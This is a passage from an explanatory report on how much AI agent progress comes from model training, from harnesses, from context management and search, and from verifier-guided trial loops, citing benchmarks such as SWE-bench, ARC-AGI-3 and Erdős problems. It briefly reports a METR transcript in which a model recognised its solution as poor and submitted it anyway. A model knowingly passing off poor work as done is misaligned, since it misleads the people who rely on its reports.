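| 50 | 120 billion | 13 |

Training has the same effect in every row, and the base model usually gets each choice right. If a problem takes ten choices, a study that allows 256 attempts would find that the base model could already solve it, but with 50 choices the base model would need an impractical number of attempts. The table assumes the model gets no feedback until the end. An agent that can check each choice needs far fewer attempts.

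The finding of Yue and colleagues is compatible with a capability threshold. Errors build up over the many steps of a long task, so training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can be enough for it to cross a threshold on such tasks.

Another advantage of training over repeated sampling is that it needs a verifier only while the model is learning, whereas choosing among 100 attempts needs one every time. A model that has learned to make better choices on problems with known answers may also make better choices on problems that nobody can check automatically. Counts of solved benchmark problems don't measure how far this transfer goes.

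### Do these results apply to the strongest models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained for hundreds or a few thousand steps on problems with short answers. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish details of their training, but it is certainly far larger, since Ord read roughly 10,000-fold growth from early o1 to o3 in OpenAI's charts. Yue and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake its base model.

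More training could either narrow or expand the range of problems a model can solve. More of the same kind may narrow it further, as it did over the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues recorded. But a laboratory can keep adding harder problems, give partial credit when every attempt fails, or let the model work with tools for hours. The small experiments closest to this, which used a curriculum or searches, are the ones that found some expansion.

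A recent base model also may not show what a model was like before it learned to reason. Zhang and colleagues found that making Qwen3-4B's base version begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained version does, recovered about a third of the improvement in pass@1. They cite earlier work that traces this cue to Qwen3's training data. If the base model had already been trained on many worked solutions in that style, some of the abilities it seemed to have before reinforcement learning may have come from other reasoning models.

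Even when researchers know exactly how a model was trained, it is hard to tell what caused its gains. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that better benchmark scores may come from quirks of the training process instead of better reasoning. For the strongest models, outsiders can't measure how many attempts the base model would need to match the trained one, because they don't have access to the base model.

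## How much comes from the software around the model?

Outsiders can run the same model in different harnesses (the software around the model), or different models in the same harness, even though they can't inspect how the strongest models were trained. On programming benchmarks, the established harnesses mostly get similar scores from the same model, while newer models score far higher in an unchanged harness. Some gaps between harnesses are very large, but many of those occur because one harness holds the model back.

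### What a richer harness adds

The simplest harness does little beyond running Auto-GPT's basic loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR uses a loop of this kind called ReAct. A similar harness for programming, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. To repair the double charge, the model would have to type commands to find the payment code, print the files, change them and run the tests.

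Richer harnesses add to this loop. Claude Code can start subagents, which are separate runs of the model that search the code or plan the next steps and then report back. Codex stays closer to a plain loop but has a better tool for editing files. Both give the model long instructions, including one to keep a to-do list. Triframe, METR's second harness, uses several copies of the model to choose each action. One copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

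Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Model*, 2026) added such parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The table shows the change in score, in points.

| Part added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
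| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

To-do lists helped a little, but general-purpose subagents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores. So a more elaborate harness doesn't always improve results.

The useful parts of the harness seem to have improved how the agents explored. When Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild a program called jq, it ran the original 133 times in the plain harness and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, it had the opposite problem in the plain harness, where it ran the original only three times and passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, but the overall figures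 also suggest that the gain didn't come from reading more text. The full harness more than doubled Qwen's tool calls but increased the text it read by only 16%.

### The same harness with newer models

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified includes many models run in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. With this harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.9% and Claude 4 Opus solved 67.6%. If the harness stayed essentially the same between these runs, the 24-point rise came from the models.

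However, the benchmark has serious faults. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

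Some of the 24 points may therefore come from memorized fixes. Memorization would also make harnesses look less important than they are, because a model that has memorized a fix hardly needs a harness to help find it.

Other benchmarks show large gains from new models. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Flash model solved 54.4% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, and that its successor, V4.1-Flash, solved 74.2%. Both models were released in the same year and presumably tested in the same harness, though DeepSeek did the testing itself.

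### The same model in different harnesses

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose harnesses were leading it to underrate the strongest models. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models.

METR compared the time horizons using a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times to see how easily the comparison could have come out differently. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were almost even. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%, but the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

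Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising as it approached the limit of 8 million tokens per run, so the company harnesses might have needed more tokens. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and in a preliminary measurement the time horizon barely changed.

In METR's transcripts, the company harnesses didn't suit the test in some ways. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. On another task, which limited the number of times it could query a function, it used up most of its queries in several runs with an automated script that didn't print the results.

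METR's test can't rule out a moderate advantage for the company harnesses. METR ran the general GPT-5 in Codex, not the version OpenAI had trained for coding, and its connection to both harnesses was a little rough. METR doubts that the coding version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling would equal three to six months of progress at the rates METR has measured.

Several other studies also find small differences between harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran the same combinations unchanged. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a simple rerun did. Where they had enough data to put a limit on the difference between two harnesses, the limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

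*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) compared three harnesses with two models and found gaps in success rate of 0 to 8 points, nearly all small enough to be chance. With only 50 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The harnesses differed much more in token use, by up to 40 times per solved task. So the choice of harness may determine whether an agent is worth using even if it hardly changes the success rate.

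The companies' published scores also don't seem to depend on special harnesses. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built one simple harness with small adjustments for each family of models. Models using it matched or exceeded the published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark.

### A good harness or a badly matched one?

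The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps. It compares harnesses made for one benchmark with a generalist harness that has the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. In the paper, the specialised harness SWE-Agent won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. In later leaderboard results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

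These gaps probably come more from a weak generalist harness than from a very good specialised one. Models can score decently without SWE-Agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, solved over half of the full benchmark with little more than a command line, so GPT-5 must have been struggling with something other than the bugs when it scored 12%. The generalist harness also cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks, so its agents may have done less work before they stopped.

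Faults in a harness can be hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently, making the model look worse than it is. They found only after an expensive set of runs that another harness contained examples from the test. On three of their other benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

A harness that works well for most models can also be wrong for a particular one. Gupta and colleagues found that most models work better when the harness numbers the lines of a file, but Grok had trouble telling the line numbers from the code. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls improved their results, because they checked more and assumed less. Gemini and Grok often responded to the same instruction by making empty calls until they reached 50.

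Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries or checks on the model's output. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

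| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The scores in the table vary much more between harnesses than between models, with average variances of 18.5 and 2.4 respectively (a ratio of 7.8).

This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses went into the table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was bound to be small. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus within about three months, but their scores in mini-SWE-agent have a variance of about 41, more than twice the variance between harnesses in this table. The minimal harness also seems to have been a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 scored only slightly higher in it than Claude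 3.7 Sonnet did in mini-SWE-agent, although GPT-5.4 was tested on a different selection of problems and had only 50 steps.

The models' ranking changed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons, but three of those changes depend on a half-point lead, which is one run out of 200. The claim may well be right for someone choosing between this month's best models. It does little to explain why agents improved over two years, because it explicitly excludes models that differ a lot in ability.

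Good harness design can still improve results. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used an agent to revise a harness repeatedly and compared each change's predicted effect with the next round of results. It reports that this raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% with the same model. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an optimised harness averaged 78.1% across six settings, compared with 68.6% for mini-SWE-agent. Adding a second copy of the model to supervise the first raised the average to 81.1%, but also used more test-time compute.

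A harness can add more when it removes a severe bottleneck. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context of about 20,000 tokens. With a harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model got stuck, the model solved 72 of 169 problems, up from 43. Context handling is also a likely reason GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between two harnesses.

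### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

The software around the model seems to matter less for bug repairs as models improve. Hu and colleagues compared results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. OpenHands, a richer harness, scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

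Part of this decline occurs because better models leave fewer failures for a harness to fix. A third harness, listed only as "Tools", added 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, but it removed nearly the same share of failures with each model (22% and 21%). For OpenHands, that share fell from 29% to 16%.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own tests with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, it was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle, and almost zero for the strongest, at 34.3% against 33.7%. Weak models may be unable to use a complicated harness, and strong ones can manage without it.

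On ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, which gives agents open-ended jobs that use existing code, they found instead that OpenCode consistently helped only the stronger models. It added 8.8 and 7.3 points on the full ProgramBench for the strongest model in each family. Rebuilding a program takes far more steps than a typical repair, so even a strong model has more chances to make mistakes. Companies may also have trained their models more on bug repairs than on these newer tasks.

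*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests how much the software around the model, or harness, affects performance on GAIA, a set of tasks that require web searches, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace registered his predictions in advance, including that stronger models would depend less on the harness. He ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two harnesses that have the model plan before acting.

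The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for the three Anthropic models, from weakest to strongest. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction was right at the easier level, but at the harder level Opus, the most capable of the three models, gained the most. It scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% in a harness where one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third reviews the result. Counting the faulty runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. The gap was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result for Opus doesn't apply to strong models in general.

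The 28 points also can't all be attributed to planning, because the ReAct loop had different tools. It had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, gave Opus about the same advantage, so the tools could account for much of that advantage.

Both studies also switched off the models' thinking modes. Starace had planned to leave them on but found the costs too unpredictable. A model without a chain of thought may benefit a lot from a harness that makes it write a plan first, but a reasoning model would often make that plan anyway. The gains from a richer harness may therefore be smaller in ordinary use, at least where they come from planning.

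### Training models inside harnesses

AI companies now train models inside harnesses, so the models learn to do some of what the harness used to do. This makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors. In 2023, Auto-GPT had to prompt GPT-4 to criticise itself, but reasoning models often do this in their chain of thought without being prompted.

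DeepSeek gives an unusually detailed account of such training. It trained V4.1-Flash by reinforcement learning inside several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode, in a harness called Pi and in its own harness. It then merged models from different runs and trained the result further. For a mode where several agents work together, it rewarded the model for delegating and communicating as well as for solving the task.

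This may explain why subagents help some models and not others. Hu and colleagues added general-purpose subagents from outside the models, which lowered the models' scores. DeepSeek's trained team of agents did better than its single agent on ProgramBench at every time limit, peaking at 30% compared with 20%. But DeepSeek compared them at equal time, and a team working in parallel can use many more tokens in the same time.

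Training in one harness could make a model dependent on it. To check this, DeepSeek ran the finished model in eight harness configurations. Its DeepSWE scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, a spread less than half the gain over the previous model. The model scored highest in mini-SWE-agent, which DeepSeek doesn't mention using in training, and lowest in OpenCode, which DeepSeek says it did use. At least for this model, what it learned in training carried over to a very simple harness.

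Training models inside harnesses also limits what a swap can show about the causes of past gains. Suppose a company adds a to-do list to its harness and then trains its next model there. The new model learns to keep track of its plans and does just as well in a plain loop. Researchers who test it without the harness will attribute the whole gain to the model, although the idea began as a feature of the software. Conversely, a model that depends on a particular editing tool may do badly without it, which makes the harness seem more important than it would be for a model with different training.

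### The coding agents of December 2025

Programmers who noticed a change at the end of 2025 often credited Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together. METR's tests are the best available check on this because they included that pair. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of more than five hours in a plain loop and did no better in Claude Code. Earlier in 2025, METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and seen no major improvement. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did better than the older models with or without Claude Code.

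That suggests the model was the main reason agents could complete longer tasks. Willison's experience fits this, since he had used Claude Code for months before Opus 4.5 made Claude Code's first attempts reliable. Part of the improvement may have come from Anthropic training Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that Claude models are reportedly trained for use with specific harnesses. But the improvement was in the model itself, because it remained when METR tested the model without Claude Code.

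METR's agents worked alone, whereas the programmers in December mostly gave their agents instructions, answered their questions and reviewed the results. A harness that speeds up this work can bring an agent past the usefulness threshold without raising its success rate, just as better tests can for the billing repair. None of these harness studies measured how much time people spent briefing agents and checking their work.

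## How much comes from finding and holding more information?

An agent that fails at a task can succeed with the same model if it has better information. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the harness threw away its private reasoning after every move and 98.6% when it kept the reasoning. But an older model stayed below 40% with similar help, so the model still mattered. In mathematics, agents that went through problems listed as open found existing answers at least as often as they produced new ones.

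### Three ways to have a fact

Suppose the double charge happens because the payment service sometimes reports that a request has failed and then completes it. A model may have learned this in training if the service's manual was on the web. The engineer may also paste the manual into the context, or the agent may search for it.

If the agent has this fact in 30% of its runs, repairs the bug in 60% of those and never repairs it without the fact, it succeeds in 18% of all runs. If it has the fact in 90% of runs, it succeeds in 54%, although it reasons no better than before.

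Training covers far more than any context can hold, but it ends at a cutoff date and leaves out private material such as a company's logs. Text in the context can be exact and minutes old, but space is limited and someone has to choose what goes in. Search can reach much more, but only if the agent suspects a fact exists and knows what to look for.

A model can also know a fact without having a usable copy of it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a question about algebraic groups whose general case was not in the literature. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, an agent that Liu's group runs on GPT-5.5 with a search engine for 8.51 million mathematical statements, found a proof in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas has to quote every result it cites in full, so it searched the web for the theorem by its number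 and cited a survey instead. The survey's version left out the part that the proof needed. Rethlas also has a second agent that checks proofs, so its success can't be attributed to search alone.

### Why a longer window is not the same as usable context

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can process at once. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives each token a score and then a share of influence proportional to e^score. The total is fixed, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others.

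In a simplified case, one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token. It gets 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, 18% when there are 100,000, and 2% when there are a million. Real models have many attention mechanisms and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, but a fact in the context window can still have little effect.

In a long run, much of the text a model reads is its own, and Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in it can cause new ones. Mittal measured a decline within runs, but that doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the work changes as a run goes on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions only a slight loss from working with a fuller window. Newer models don't always use long texts better than older ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the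 model* reports that Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra had got worse at long-context reasoning.

When a run no longer fits in the context window, the simplest harnesses drop the oldest text. Compaction keeps a summary instead, but the summary can leave out a detail that matters later. That may be why compression lowered scores in Hu and colleagues' tests. Compaction seems to work better for OpenAI's models, perhaps because OpenAI trained them with it.

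An agent can also store its results outside the context and fetch them when needed. Danus, a larger system that Liu helped build, keeps a graph of facts that a checking agent has accepted. Each worker agent loads only the statements it needs and reads a proof only when it needs the technique. Plans and dead ends go into a separate shared memory, whose contents the agents don't treat as established. In one run of about five days, Danus collected 3,157 facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them. Pharos, its successor for stronger models, drops several of Danus's parts but keeps the fact graph. Better models may therefore need less detailed guidance but still need external storage.

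### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of held information because the player has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. The games leave out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so remembered facts and web searches should help very little. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the levels.

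When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The rise therefore mostly reflects improvements in the models, including in how well they take notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. For example, one short line recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

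The same interface may be fairer to some models than to others. OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8%, and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol then had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, which would leave room for about 43 frames if each took 4,000 characters. In one run on *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a scoreboard from the software company Agno, Sol needed about 290 actions per game to finish the 25 public games.

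OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

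ARC Prize now also reports results from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context management that the model's own company designed. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
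| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Each row compares the same model on the same games, so the difference comes from what the harness preserves. Extra computation can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

The benefit of longer thinking also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra probably spent much of the extra thinking working out again what it had already understood. The odd drop from "none" to "low" may have occurred because Astra, when it had no private reasoning, put more of its thinking into notes it could keep.

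### How much of this belongs to the model?

Comparing the two OpenAI models, both at maximum effort, roughly separates the effect of the model itself from the effect of its access to its own earlier work.

| | ARC Prize's own harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The highest score is about 85 points above the lowest. Changing the model first adds 49 points, and then changing the context management adds 36. In the reverse order, the context management adds 25 and the model adds 60, so the model accounts for more of the gain either way. Sol's scores come from the public games and Astra's from a separate Semi-Private set. This difference probably makes the model's share look too small, because Sol did worse on the Semi-Private games in the one harness for which it has both scores.

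The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, is between different models running in different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

A richer harness can narrow the gap between the models much further. On Agno's scoreboard, Sol scored 96.15 on the public games in a run labelled "cold", presumably one without notes from earlier runs. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. So with the right support these models could do most of the reasoning, which is evidence against a capability threshold between Sol and Astra on such games. But a harness built for these particular games may supply part of the solution, which is why Chollet excludes such harnesses.

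Models also differ in what they can do with the same information. Agno gave several models the manuals Sol had written for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 in its better run, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 50.10 when its run stopped. None of Agno's ten runs tested these models without the manuals, so the benefit of the manuals is unknown.

By November 2026, the strongest models had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic at between 97% and just over 99%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55%, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which provides all the information at the start. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so some of this gap may also come from context management.

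### When the answer is already in a paper

GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which collects questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced these as solutions to previously unsolved problems. He deleted the post after Bloom objected that "open" on the site only means that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. The searches were useful for Bloom's list, but they weren't evidence that GPT-5 could prove what mathematicians had failed to prove.

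A larger screening had a similar result. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The project settled 13 of them, eight by locating earlier solutions. The other five solutions, 0.7% of the conjectures, appear to be new, and Liu credits Aletheia with solving only four open problems by itself.

Even those numbers depend on how well people have searched for earlier results. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the result is new.

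Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, kept a more detailed record for the theory of Banach spaces, a branch of mathematical analysis. Their software collected 1,433 papers that seemed to contain open questions. Agents then searched for answers and attempted proofs, and sorted the results into categories. These are the counts for questions that the agents claimed to have settled completely:

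| Type of answer | Number |
|---|---|
| New proof | 126 |
| New counterexample | 102 |
| Another paper answers the question explicitly | 140 |
| A known theorem answers it once the agent reformulates the question | 116 |

So 256 answers came from the literature, compared with 228 that the agents claimed as new. The true number of new answers is probably lower than 228. Acuaviva and Acuaviva had reviewed 41 other results from the project and rejected ten. They also warn that their literature searches weren't exhaustive, so some of the 228 may already be in papers that the agents didn't find.

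### Is finding the right paper an ability?

Defenders of the models reply that recognising the relevant paper in an unfamiliar field is itself a skill that earlier models lacked. The paper may use different words for the same objects, or prove a general theorem without mentioning the special case in question.

The 116 reformulated answers are the best evidence for this, because the agent had to notice that a known theorem applied, which takes some mathematical understanding. The 140 explicit answers are weaker evidence, because some may have appeared years after the original question, and an agent could find those by following later work on the topic.

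The evidence that earlier models lacked the skill is weaker. Auto-GPT could search the web in 2023 and still failed at most practical tasks, so access to search wasn't enough. But nobody was testing it on specialist mathematics. Acuaviva and Acuaviva used only one generation of models. To show progress, they would have had to give an older model the same questions and search tools.

Current agents can also miss connections close to their own work. Liu describes two conjectures about the same family of polynomials. Rethlas refuted one after nearly five hours, but didn't identify the consequences of its construction for the other. Human mathematicians generalised the construction and refuted both.

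### Old answers in the training data

A model can also produce an existing answer without searching for it. Training contamination means that a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution that it couldn't have worked out.

Suppose an old model solves 40% of a benchmark's problems. A new model is no better at solving unfamiliar problems, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the benchmark from its training data. It answers that 30% from memory and solves 40% of the remaining 70%, for a total of 58%. The score alone doesn't show whether the 18-point rise came from memory or better reasoning. Memorised fixes may have inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified in this way.

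The safest test uses new problems whose solutions nobody has published. A closed-book test, in which the model can't search, isn't enough because the model may have memorized the solutions during training. Problems newer than the training data prevent this, but an agent with web access may still find published solutions.

To limit contamination, ARC Prize reports top scores only on games or puzzles it keeps off the web (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could the public games being easier. Astra's 99.9% is on the Semi-Private set, so it can't have come from memorising the public games, though practice on similar games may have helped.

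In mathematics, the First Proof project came close to the safest test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research but held back their own proofs, which had never been online. According to Liu, experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions to be correct, and most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. So both systems could prove research-level statements without a published solution to find or remember. The results don't show how much of this ability was new, because there are no scores for older models on the same lemmas.

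In May 2026, the mathematician Ronnie Cheng had just finished a paper whose main results GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't prove, and he delayed posting it so that Liu's group could try. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress with the group's prompt either. Three runs of Rethlas produced proofs that its own checking agent rejected. Danus, whose workers also ran on GPT-5.5, proved the results in the five-day run that collected 3,157 facts. It couldn't have copied Cheng's proof, which hadn't been posted, and it didn't have a newer model from OpenAI. But besides better memory, it had seven workers, a planning agent from Anthropic, constant checking and about 50 hours of active work, so the run doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

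## How far does repeated trial with feedback carry a model?

Repeated trial with feedback can make up for a lot of missing ability when a computer can score attempts accurately with little computation and the score can rise in small steps. It still works much better with a better model. On one geometry problem, a small Qwen model scored 24.5% in a simple loop, and its slightly larger successor scored 56% in the same loop with the same number of attempts.

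### The loop, step by step

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions of the loop. This version needs a starting program and a verifier that scores each program.

1. Propose: show the model the best program so far and ask for a number of changed versions.
2. Run every version.
3. Score the results with the verifier.
4. Keep the best: if the top new version scores at least as well as the current best program, it takes that program's place.
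5. Revise: return to the first step with the program now in the lead, until the budget runs out.

Beck and colleagues ask the model for 64 or 512 versions of a program per round. The model never changes, and only the best program and its score carry over to the next round.

Repeated trial with feedback can make up for lower ability by letting a model make improvements one at a time. Suppose a good solution is five improvements away, and each proposal has a 5% chance of making the next one. A model working in a loop needs 20 proposals per improvement on average, or 100 in total. A model that has to make all five improvements in a single attempt, with the same 5% chance for each, needs 3.2 million attempts on average. If a better model has a 10% chance, these averages fall to 50 and 100,000. The better model therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 32 without the loop, but only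 by a factor of two with it.

These savings require a verifier whose score rises with each partial improvement. If the only test for the double charge in the billing program either passes or fails, a half-finished repair scores the same as a useless one, and the loop can't use the score to choose which to keep. Error messages may still help the agent.

The money and time each trial takes also matter. A hundred proposals cost a dollar at a cent each, but testing them takes over three months if each needs a day-long experiment and has to wait for the previous one.

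The chance that a proposal improves the program also tends to shrink as the program gets better. If that chance starts at 5% and halves after every improvement, the first five improvements take 620 proposals on average, and the tenth alone takes 10,240.

### Can a model be its own verifier?

Auto-GPT's self-criticism could help only if the model could find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

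Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's score even when it fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, then fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 5 correct answers and loses 7.5, so its score falls to 72.5. If a verifier tells it which answers are wrong, it revises only those and its score rises to 80.

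Outside feedback still matters for newer agents. The programming agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually missed their own first mistake, but failing tests and error messages helped them recover.

Models are also poor at predicting how well their work will score. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents running on GLM-4.7 predicted a range for each program's score before testing it. The score fell within that range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the loop. The agents usually overestimated their scores, and their predictions didn't improve during a run. A version of the loop without predictions did no worse.

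### From two million programs to 150

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success for this kind of loop in mathematics. It kept a large collection of programs and showed the model some of the high-scoring ones. It divided the collection into groups, called islands, so that the search wouldn't settle on one approach too soon. According to Smith, FunSearch went through 2 million programs to find a single mathematical construction, which cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

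AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, could rewrite whole codebases, whereas FunSearch had changed short fragments. It matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20%. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the same year, has needed as few as 150 samples. It rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several models to call.

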